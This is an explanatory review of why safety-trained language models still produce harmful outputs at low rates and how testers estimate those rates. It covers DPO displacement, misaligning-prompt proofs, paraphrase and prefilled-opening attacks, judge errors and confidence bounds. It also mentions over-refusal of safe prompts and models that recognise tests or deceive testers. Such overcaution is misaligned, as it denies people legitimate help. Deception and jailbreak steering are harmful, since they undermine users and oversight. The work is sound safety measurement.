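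How shallow the change is depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that trains in stages, so standard DPO had an effect beyond the opening, but a much weaker one. These figures apply only to the 200 answers supplied to the models. A model could become very unlikely to produce those answers and still be likely to produce a different unsafe answer after the same opening.

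Another approach moves the point that most affects safety to later in the output, rather than strengthening the whole answer. The system in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses a request, commits to a decision, and then replies. Safety training changed its probabilities most around the decision, not at the first few tokens. Replacing the decision with its opposite made replies safer or less safe accordingly, although training had also made the replies themselves somewhat more robust. Sampling the wrong decision could therefore still lead to an unsafe reply, much as sampling an unsafe opening does in an ordinary model.

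Safety training may still affect more than the surface of a model. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings, and that it doesn't show that training leaves a model's core reasoning unchanged. Some studies have located parts of a model associated with refusal, but this doesn't mean that safety as a whole is a separate filter that can be removed.

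For a given prompt, a developer can measure the two factors separately. The developer can write a non-refusing opening into the model's answer, let the model continue, and count how often the continuation is harmful. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the model to produce the opening itself. The developer should try several openings, since the model might produce any of them. If half of the continuations are unsafe, the model's safety on that prompt depends almost entirely on its first few tokens, which also makes it sensitive to the sampling settings. In the earlier example with three possible opening tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 made "Sure" about 74 times as likely.

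### When preference training favours the wrong answer

The causes so far leave some probability on unsafe answers. Preference training can also increase that probability, even on the prompts it uses to teach refusals. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt and rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one. Only the ratio matters, so both probabilities can fall as long as the dispreferred answer's falls faster. Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever the pair loses goes to other answers.

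An invented case with two refusals shows how this can go wrong:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal (preferred) | 30% | 20% |
| Vague refusal (dispreferred) | 30% | 1% |
| Compliance (not in the pair) | 40% | 79% |

Before training, the clear refusal and the vague one were equally likely. The clear one is now 20 times as likely as the vague one, so the training succeeded by its own measure, but the model also complies nearly twice as often as before.

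Razin and colleagues call this effect likelihood displacement. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), they showed with theory and experiments that it can move probability from the preferred answer to answers with the opposite meaning, even when training is meant to make a model refuse unsafe prompts. They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers are too similar. They scored each pair by how similar its answers are in the model's internal representation, and removing the pairs with high scores prevented the failure.

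A handful of samples would expose a large displacement, but a small one could go unnoticed. If preference training moved a tenth of a percentage point of probability to compliant answers, the harm probability would rise to at least one in 1,000, and most tests that sample a prompt a few dozen times would still find nothing. Measuring the same prompt on saved copies of the model from before and after preference training would show whether the harm probability rose. A rise would suggest displacement, because slow learning and rare sampling can explain only why the probability stopped falling.

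### How strong the direct evidence is

The best evidence would come from sampling a model many times on the exact prompts it was trained on. Research on unlearning comes close to this. Unlearning is extra training that tries to remove chosen information from a model, such as private facts about a person. The developer normally knows in advance what the model should forget, so a tester can ask about the material that the training targeted.

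Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding. *Leak@k* (2025) instead samples answers repeatedly and measures how the chance of a leak grows with the number of attempts. It concludes that unlearned models still reveal the information when their answers are sampled. One example shows why early tokens matter. After the model happened to sample the sensitive token "1", it became much more confident about "3" and "years", the tokens that completed the secret. Earlier researchers had proposed reducing leaks by making the model's output less varied. *Leak@k* objects that good unlearning should keep the variety and still never produce the sensitive tokens.

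This is evidence that training can change a model's usual answer to a targeted prompt without eliminating the unwanted one. It is weaker evidence of how often a model would give dangerous instructions. A leaked fact may take only two or three tokens, while useful instructions take hundreds. Safety training also generally aims to make a model refuse, not to erase what it knows.

There is little direct evidence for harmful requests. The DistilGPT2 experiment comes closest to a clean test, since the prompt was certainly in the training data and the probabilities were exact, but the model was tiny and the task artificial. Razin and colleagues show that refusal training can backfire, which is different from leaving a small probability of harm. The theorems on slow learning assume a separate logit for every output, which no language model has. Research on first tokens explains how a model that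 normally refuses could still be dangerous after an unusual opening, but it doesn't give the probability of a harmful output for a prompt known to be in the training data. The repeated tests by Angell and colleagues measured small harm probabilities on real requests, but didn't establish whether training had covered those requests.

It is therefore well established that training on a prompt doesn't reduce the probability of a harmful response to zero, and there are good reasons to expect that the remaining probability will sometimes be large enough to matter. None of these studies shows whether that probability is typically one in 10,000 or one in a billion for a current model. A developer could find out by training on a known set of harmful requests, keeping a similar set out of training, and sampling responses to both many thousands of times. Few people outside the companies that build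 the strongest models could run this test on those models, because it requires knowing what was in the training data.

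## Finding the cause when the prompt was not covered in training

A developer who searches the safety training data for a prompt that produced an unsafe output may find nothing like it. No training set can include everything a user might type, but this does not make such failures inevitable, because models often answer safely on prompts they never trained on. A missing prompt therefore explains a failure only if the model also generalized badly to it.

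### The counting argument

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A training set of a trillion different prompts would include only one in 10⁸⁸ of them. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ were a sensible request, there would be 10⁵⁰ sensible requests, far more than a training set could include, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

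This proves that training leaves out almost every possible prompt, but not that the model fails on any of them. A child who has learned to add by practising a few dozen sums can add any of the about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers. Similarly, language models reply to new questions in grammatical sentences, even though training leaves out almost every possible question.

The average failure rate in deployment has two parts:

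failure rate = (1 − u) × p_covered + u × p_uncovered

Here u is the share of traffic that training didn't cover, and the two p's are the average harm probabilities on covered and uncovered prompts. At most, the count shows that u is close to 1 if a prompt is "covered" only when it appeared word for word in training. If p_uncovered were one in a trillion, the overall probability of harm would be tiny even with u at 1. The argument therefore needs a second premise about how often the model gives unsafe answers to prompts it hasn't seen.

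### Arguments that safety is unpredictable in principle

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a strong version of the argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion essay in Scientific American. Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the endless prompts and situations a model can face. Arvan points out that a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity at the start of 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date fits both rules equally well. That date has passed, but the argument works with any later one. Arvan concludes that researchers can never reliably extrapolate from safety tests.

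All finite evidence fits infinitely many rules. An engineer's tests of a bridge fit the rule that it will hold until some later date and then collapse, but the tests are still useful because there are good reasons to think that rule unlikely. Counting the rules that fit a language model's behaviour doesn't show how likely training is to produce a bad one. Arvan also gives reasons to worry about language models in particular, such as that they can recognise tests and sometimes deceive the people running them. Experiments can check these claims, and they support his conclusion better than the argument about infinitely many rules does. He proposes using incentives and deterrence, as societies do with people, but this also relies on extrapolation, since a person's past conduct fits infinitely many rules too.

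Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue from computational complexity instead. They treat writing an answer as a game in which the model decides, token by token, what belongs in the answer, and they count each departure from the safest response it could give as a mistake. The Littlestone dimension is the lowest limit on mistakes that any strategy can guarantee, and here it depends on the set of safe responses. Earlier researchers had proved, under an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, that no fast algorithm can approximate this number in general. Spelda and Stritecky infer that a model's mistakes can be unpredictable, which they say may help safety because attackers face the same difficulty.

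The hardness result is about the general problem, and the set of safe responses for a particular model could be an easy case. A developer can also estimate a harm probability by sampling without a guaranteed limit on mistakes, and attackers can likewise keep trying prompts until one works. The proof assumes that training has made the model able to give the safe response, so it has little bearing on prompts that training missed.

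### A proof that misaligning prompts exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a more specific result. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. It describes the text a model writes without any prompt as a mixture of two parts:

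P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part. The theorem has three assumptions:

- α is above zero.
- The average score of P₋ is at or below some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes first.
- P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable. However many sentences of P₋'s text have come before, the two parts' predictions for the next sentence differ by more than β on average, measured by KL divergence.

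Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

The prompt consists of text that has a high probability under P₋. Each sentence is evidence that the text comes from P₋, and on average multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by at least e^β. After enough sentences, the model samples its continuation almost entirely from P₋.

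Making the bad part rarer gives little protection, because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of α. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, an α of one in a billion requires a prompt of about 5 sentences. If training made the bad part another billion times rarer, about 9 sentences would be enough. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula, so more data helps only if it changes α or β.

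Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2 13B, with a copy they had fine-tuned to behave badly standing in for P₋. They fed text from this copy to the safety-trained model. The model lost its good behaviour after roughly three sentences, about as many as their estimates of α and β implied. They tested only disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would produce dangerous instructions.

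The theorem proves that misaligning prompts exist, but not that ordinary users write them. Someone asking for a recipe is unlikely to type several sentences in the style of the model's worst behaviour, so a model could satisfy every assumption and still have a negligible failure rate in ordinary use. The assumptions also require more than splitting the model's distribution into a better and a worse part, which is always possible. The worse part of a real model might behave well after some prompts, or become hard to tell apart from the better part, and either would break the assumptions. The theorem also covers only the model itself, and a developer can limit the length of prompts or add a separate filter.

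### A proof about learning to avoid harm

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a more abstract problem, in which a "language" is a set of strings. An adversary picks a target language K and a harmful language H, which may overlap, from two known lists of candidates. It then reveals strings from them one at a time, labelling each with the language it comes from. After each string, a learner has to produce a new one that is in K but not in H, without being told whether it was right. The learner succeeds if it makes no mistakes after some point.

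Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, without a harmful language H, a learner can always succeed if the candidates are infinite languages that can be put in a list. Anastasopoulos and colleagues proved that adding H makes the task at least as hard as identifying exactly which language the examples come from, a problem long known to be unsolvable in general. Their proof supposes that a safe generator exists and uses it to compare pairs of languages. When one language is K and the other is H, the generator can find a safe string only if K is not contained in H. A learner could therefore use the generator's outputs to determine which candidates are contained in others, which is enough to identify the right one.

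The task becomes solvable if every possible K contains infinitely many strings outside every possible H. The learner can then cautiously assume the smallest plausible K and the largest plausible H and still have safe strings left to produce. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that the task is achievable with narrow definitions of harm, but that a very broad definition can make it impossible.

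*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), another paper in this framework, describes the approach as non-probabilistic and its impossibility results as independent of a model's architecture. The results are general for this reason, but without probabilities they can't supply a failure rate. A learner that made one mistake in its first thousand outputs, one in the next million, one in the next billion and so on would count as a failure because its mistakes never stop, even though it would be extremely safe in practice.

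### Why finite data rule out a worst-case guarantee

Finite safety data can't guarantee safe behaviour on every input, as Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) say of their own system in *Barrier Steering*. The system, BarrierSteer, uses examples of safe and unsafe answers to learn which of a model's internal states tend to go with unsafe text, and pushes the model away from those states as it writes. They say it can't provide a worst-case guarantee because the safety data are finite while the space of possible outputs and internal states is enormous, and because a state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text.

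This doesn't imply that the system will fail often, and in their tests it generalized well in some ways and poorly in others. They trained it on 320 harmful behaviours and tested it on 80 different ones, using nine kinds of attack that also appeared in training. The average success rate of these attacks fell from 51.2% to 0.8% on Ministral-8B and from 19.5% to zero on Gemma-2-9B. Protection was weaker against a tenth kind of attack that was absent from training, whose success rate fell from 74% to 19.6% on Ministral-8B but only from 70% to 53% on Gemma-2-9B. This attack also adapts to the defence, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason it worked better.

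In another test, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. On prompts from all 14 categories, a single barrier cut the rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, so training on one category also reduced harmful answers in others. Combining all 14 barriers cut the rate to 0.9%. These tests used greedy decoding, so even a result of zero doesn't establish how often sampling would produce an unsafe answer.

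### Measuring how much is missing

Whether gaps in coverage matter depends partly on how often users' prompts fall into them. A developer can estimate this with a method that Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and I. J. Good published in 1953. The developer sorts a sample of N prompts into kinds and counts N₁, the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

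chance that the next prompt is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

This works because a prompt picked at random from the sample can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its kind is missing from the rest of the sample only if that kind appeared once. This is true of N₁ of the N prompts, so the chance is N₁/N. If a million prompts include 2,000 kinds seen once, about 0.2% of new prompts will be of an unseen kind. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many unseen kinds there are.

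Even if the model failed on every prompt of an unseen kind, those prompts would add at most about 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. On a service with a million prompts a day, that could still mean 2,000 failures a day, so the developer also needs to know the harm probability on such prompts. If that probability averaged one in 1,000, the prompts would cause about two failures a day.

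The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. Here are some invented figures for one sample of a million prompts:

| Definition of a kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance of an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 700,000 | 70% |
| Same request in any wording | 20,000 | 2% |
| Same narrow subject | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Same broad category of harm | 0 | 0% |

All four rows can be correct for the same data. A broad definition makes coverage look excellent but is useful only if prompts of the same kind carry similar risks.

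The method also assumes that the next prompt comes from the same source as the sample. Attackers look for unusual prompts, and a news event can produce new kinds of request overnight. Safety training data often come from hired writers or other models, so the formula's result for those data would not apply to users' prompts. To check training coverage, a developer can instead sort a sample of user prompts by kind and count those whose kind is absent from the training data.

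### Prompts that drop out of the training data

A prompt can also be missing from the training data because the developer's process discarded it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They had the model write the training examples by instructing it to refuse each harmful prompt, and used a classifier to check whether it did. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of about 40,000 prompts (19.88%) produced no acceptable refusal, and the usual procedure would have dropped them. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced the number to 79 (0.20%).

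López-Ávila and colleagues note that the dropped prompts may be the hardest ones. If a model complies with a prompt even when told to refuse, it probably needs training on that prompt more than on most others. A dataset can therefore look large and varied but lack the prompts on which the model is most likely to fail.

After training on the completed data, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though the harmful training prompts were all political. But it also refused 74% of a set of safe prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 2%, so it generalized beyond its training data partly by refusing too much. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't show how much the recovered prompts contributed.

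Adding pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts made the model better at telling the two apart. On new pairs, its refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% for harmless prompts, but also from 91.88% to 87.72% for harmful ones. Some of its earlier refusals of unseen harmful prompts had evidently come from excessive caution.

### When similar prompts carry different risks

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which casts doubt on the usual hope that a training example also protects against prompts with the same meaning. They asked xAI's Grok-3 for 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. They then estimated the harm probability for every version of each request by importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe variant of the model being tested and corrects for the difference.

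One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

For Phi-4, a rewording that mostly replaced words with near-synonyms raised the probability of failure about 200,000-fold. Sampling 10,000 answers to the original prompt would have less than a 1% chance of revealing a failure, while sampling ten answers to the reworded version would have an 88% chance.

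The table overstates the effect of a typical rewording because it compares one original with the worst of 25 alternatives. Even if the original were no different from the rest, the worst of the 25 would be riskier than it 25 times out of 26. The smallest probabilities are also uncertain because they are estimates, not counts. Although Angell and colleagues describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent, some softened the request. One original asked for help tricking a shop into a refund, while its paraphrase left out the trickery and asked how to proceed legally.

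Direct sampling confirms that much of the effect is real. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 5% with the original wording to 31% with the paraphrase for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

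A developer who groups prompts by meaning would therefore put a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-five risk in the same group. The group's average risk would also depend almost entirely on its riskiest prompt. If users were equally likely to choose any of 26 wordings, and one had a 19% probability of harm while the rest were close to zero, the average would be about 0.7%. Tests of the other 25 wordings would not reveal that risk.

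The experiment can't show that missing data caused the differences, because it is unknown whether the models' safety training included any of these requests. A developer with access to the training process can test this for a particular failure. The developer writes several hundred versions of the failing request, adds half of them to the training data with safe answers, and trains a copy of the model. A second copy gets the same amount of extra refusal training on unrelated requests, because any extra refusal training may make a model more cautious. The developer then samples both copies many times on the versions left out of training, and on similar harmless requests to check for excessive refusals.

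If the first copy's harm probability falls much further than the second's, and the first copy still answers the harmless requests, missing coverage was probably a large part of the cause. If the first copy's harm probability hardly changes, the developer should look for a cause that also affects covered prompts, such as a reward model that scores some unsafe answers too highly.

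## Counting failures directly and judging what zero failures shows

The simplest way to estimate a harm probability is direct sampling, which means drawing outputs from the model, counting the unsafe ones and dividing by the number of draws. This works on any model a tester can query, even without access to its parameters. But the judge that labels outputs as safe or unsafe makes mistakes, and a rare failure may not appear in the sample.

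### Deciding what to count

Testers should define what counts as a failure before drawing any outputs, because they may be tempted to change the definition after reading them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, human reviewers graded answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or higher as harmful, which included answers that gave some relevant information with heavy caveats. The reviewers graded willingness to comply, so malicious code counted even if it wouldn't run. That standard suits a test of whether a model refuses, but a test of how much damage a model could enable needs a stricter threshold.

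The failure probability and the sample size also depend on whether the tester counts single answers or whole conversations. If each answer has a one-in-100,000 chance of being unsafe and a conversation contains 20 answers, the chance of an unsafe answer in a conversation is about one in 5,000. Answers within a conversation depend on the ones before them, so 1,000 conversations of 20 answers are not 20,000 independent draws. If the tester cares about whole conversations or tasks, the sample size is 1,000. A service that caches answers may return the same output many times, and those copies count as one draw.

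The tester should also fix the number of draws in advance, along with the prompt and sampling settings. If the tester instead stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of draws, the estimate will be too high on average. For a true probability of one in 10,000, the average estimate would be about nine times too high, because early failures produce very large estimates, such as 10% for a failure on the tenth draw.

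### When most flagged outputs are false alarms

Take a model with a harm probability of one in 100,000, and a judge that detects 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags one safe output in 1,000. In 10 million outputs, the expected counts are:

| | Outputs | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 90 |
| Safe | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

The judge is right about 99.9% of outputs, but safe outputs are so common that its mistakes on them far outnumber the real failures. About 99% of the flagged outputs are false alarms, and the share of outputs flagged is 100 times the true harm probability.

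Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, apply the general formula, which is Bayes' rule, to judges that look for manipulation in a model's answers. If p is the true rate, d the judge's detection rate and f its false alarm rate, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures is

precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

One study tested GPT-4.1 as a judge of several kinds of manipulation, using a set in which half the answers were manipulative. For one kind, excessive caution that steers users away from legitimate topics, the judge caught 99% of cases, and 82% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the answers that were not manipulative. At the same error rates, only about 19% of its flags would be correct if 5% of answers were manipulative, and about 0.5% if 0.1% were.

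Judges vary widely in both kinds of error. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four of them with the majority view of human labellers on 596 answers. Its published figures imply that about 270 of the answers were harmful, which makes it possible to work out each judge's false alarm rate:

| Judge | Harmful answers detected | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 97% | about 16% |
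| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | about 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | about 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | about 0.6% |

The two Qwen judges raise few false alarms mainly because they rarely flag anything. More recent models are not always better. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge models on harmless conversations with AI companions and found false alarm rates from 3% to 90%, including 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4.

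These false alarm rates are probably much higher than a judge would have in a test of rare failures, where most outputs are plain refusals that are easy to recognise. Repeated tests by Angell and colleagues give a rough idea of how low the rate can be. Their judge flagged at least one of 10,000 answers for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. Even if every flag were a mistake, the false alarm rate would be only about two in 100,000, assuming it was the same for every request. That is far lower than any rate in the table, but still twice the harm probability in the example.

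*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that the same judge is less reliable. People checked 6,642 answers that the judge had flagged. The answers came from four open models that the researchers had attacked in several ways, including by repeating the plain request. Many of the answers were harmless, although the paper's counts and percentages are inconsistent about how many. The researchers then gave four other judges a set of these answers, half harmful and half harmless, and on average those judges did only slightly better than chance.

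That result means a second automatic judge may be little help in sorting real failures from false alarms. Judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The result doesn't mean judges are useless on ordinary outputs, because the set lacked obvious refusals. It included only answers that one judge had already misjudged or flagged.

### Correcting the count

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, there is a standard correction. The judge flags real failures at rate d and safe outputs at rate f, so the observed share of flagged outputs is

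r = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges. It works well for common failures. If a judge detects 90% of failures, wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs, and flags 12% of all outputs, the corrected failure rate is 10/88, or 11.4%.

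When failures are rare, the correction subtracts one number from another that is nearly equal. In the earlier example, the judge flags 0.1009% of outputs and its false alarm rate is 0.1%. The correction would recover the true rate if the tester knew both numbers exactly, but the tester has to estimate the false alarm rate from outputs that people have labelled. If people label 10,000 safe outputs and the judge flags ten of them, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.048% to 0.18%. Using the low end gives a corrected harm probability of about six in 10,000, which is 60 times too high, and using the high end gives a negative probability.

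Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that shows how much labelling would be enough. Rewritten for unsafe outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

Here n is the number of outputs the judge has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs that people have labelled to check it. Scoring more outputs shrinks only the first term. When p is tiny, the third term is nearly zero, which leaves the second term, the uncertainty about false alarms. To bring the standard error down to half the true rate in the example, people would need to label about 50 million safe outputs. In doing so they would find about 500 unsafe ones, enough to estimate the rate without the judge.

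Newer methods make better use of a limited number of labels, but they don't remove this obstacle. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to ranges that the human labels support. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when combined with grouping outputs by the judge's confidence. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller, which helps with common failures but makes little difference to an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 60.

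In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) address a slightly different question, whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. Their test uses a larger safety margin when there are few human labels to check the judge. They also show when, with large samples, adding a judge works better than using the human labels alone. If the failure rate is one in 100,000, the threshold is close to that rate and the judge detects 90% of failures, the judge's false alarm rate must be below about seven in a million to meet this condition. They warn that the approximations in their test may become less precise when failures are rare.

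Reusing one set of labels for several models can introduce a further error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured d − f for judges of exam answers. For one judge it was 0.38 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by this difference, so when it is small, small mistakes in the error rates cause large errors in the corrected result. In one comparison, correcting both models with the same labels led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The same thing could happen when comparing a model before and after safety training, because the training changes the wording of its answers and so may change how often the judge misreads them.

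For rare failures, the judge works better as a filter. In the example, people would read the 10,090 flagged outputs and find the 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by the 90% detection rate gives an estimated 100 failures in 10 million outputs, or one in 100,000. People could instead check a random 1,000 of the flagged outputs and scale up, though only about nine of those would be real failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends a similar adjustment, multiplying the judge's reported success rate for an attack by the share of its flags that are correct.

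Human reviewers make mistakes too. In that audit, the researchers checked 90 of their hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of 10,000 false alarms, they would add 500 false failures to the 90 real ones. Reviewing every confirmed failure a second time would take only about 600 more readings and would remove most of the false ones.

Reading the flagged outputs can't reveal failures the judge missed. If the Qwen2.5-7B judge in the table did the filtering, even perfect reviewers would find only about a sixth of the failures. Measuring a judge's detection rate requires many unsafe outputs, and a model that rarely fails produces few. A tester can use unsafe outputs from a less safe model instead, but the judge's detection rate on those may be higher or lower.

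### How precise a count is

Suppose that careful review has settled which outputs are unsafe. If a tester finds x failures in n independent draws, x/n is the natural estimate, and a confidence interval shows which other harm probabilities fit the result. The standard interval for this purpose comes from Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson, who published it in 1934. For 95% confidence, its two ends are:

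- the lower end: the value of p at which x or more failures would have a 2.5% chance
- the upper end: the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance

Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few failures. The 95% describes the method: if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. For 10,000 draws, the intervals are:

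| Failures found | Estimate per 10,000 | 95% interval per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 to 43 |

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of failures, not the number of draws. With one failure, the top of the estimated range for the harm probability p is more than 200 times the bottom, while ten failures narrow that ratio to about four. Finding ten failures takes about 10/p draws, or 10 million if p is one in a million.

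In a footnote, Angell and colleagues give the interval for ten failures in 10,000 samples as 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, but the upper end is a misprint for 1.8 × 10⁻³. Their 10,000-sample estimates are therefore uncertain by about a factor of two either way when the probability is one in 1,000, and by much more when it is smaller.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compare the interval for one prompt at two temperatures. They found no harmful outputs at 0.7, so the lower end of the interval stayed at zero however many outputs they drew. At 1.0 they found four, and the interval jumped each time.

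The counts are weak evidence that the model is safer at temperature 0.7, though the softmax formula gives some reason to expect this. If the harm probability and the number of draws were the same at both temperatures, all four failures would still occur at 1.0 one time in 16.

### What zero failures shows

When a test finds no failures, the upper end of the interval has a simple form. The chance of n safe outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest harm probability that the test hasn't ruled out at 95% confidence:

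p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

This is the rule of three, and the three is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded. The two-sided interval in the table allows only 2.5% at each end, so it gives about 3.7/n. Both are correct, but a report should state which one it uses.

| To show that p is at most | Clean draws needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
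| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Small tests rule out very little. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 cases in which a judge seemed to have raised a false alarm, and found no genuine false alarms. The rule of three still allows a rate of up to 12%. In one experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, a budget of 1,000 tokens was enough for only about a dozen answers to a request about explosives. None was harmful, and the upper end of the interval was 26%. (Their paper's main contribution is a way to prove lower bounds on probabilities this small without waiting for a failure to turn up.)

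Zero failures can be the most likely test result even for a model that does fail. If the probability of harm is one in 10,000 per draw, a test of 1,000 draws has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. A clean result is evidence against a rate as high as 1%, since a model that failed that often would almost certainly have been caught, but it doesn't distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 draws from one that fails once in a billion.

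An imperfect judge weakens the result further. If the judge detects a share d of unsafe outputs and flags none of the n draws, the upper bound on p is 3/(d × n). For 3 million draws with no flags, that bound is about 1.1 in a million with 90% detection, but about six in a million with the 17% detection of the Qwen2.5-7B judge.

Requiring zero failures can also reject models that meet the safety goal. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it produces no failures in 3 million draws. A model with a harm probability of one in 2 million meets the goal of one in a million but has a 78% chance of failing the test. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a harm probability of about one in 58 million.

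Developers can reduce this problem by allowing some failures in a longer test. At most one failure in about 4.7 million draws supports the same claim with the same confidence. But they have to choose that rule before they start. If they plan for 3 million draws and extend the test only when a failure appears, a model with a failure rate exactly at the limit of one in a million has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

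The bound also applies only to the prompts in the test. If a tester draws 10,000 outputs for each of 300 prompts and all 3 million are safe, the average harm probability over those 300 prompts is at most about one in a million. But the test sampled only 300 prompts from the wider traffic, so the model could always answer up to 1% of the prompts in that traffic unsafely, and the test could have missed them by chance.

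### Counting draws until the first failure

Many prompts produce no failures in any practical number of draws. For these prompts, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many draws it takes to get the first unsafe output, a number they call the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T. If every draw is independent and has the same harm probability p, the average of T is 1/p, so p can be computed from that average. But T still has a clear meaning when draws affect one another, as when an attacker adapts each attempt to the last answer.

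If a tester stops after 500 safe outputs, the tester knows only that T, the number of the draw that produces the first failure, is greater than 500. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they call such data censored. Leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, and leaving out prompts with no failures would likewise make a model look less safe than it is. Davidov and colleagues adapt survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored data, to produce a lower bound L for each prompt. They aim for the first failure to come no earlier than draw L for at least 90% of new prompts.

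Their method has two stages. They first sample a set of training prompts repeatedly and train a model to predict, from a prompt's text, how soon the first failure is likely to come. These predictions may be wrong, so they then check them on a separate set of calibration prompts. If too many failures come earlier than predicted, they lower all the bounds until the estimated share of early failures is at most 10%.

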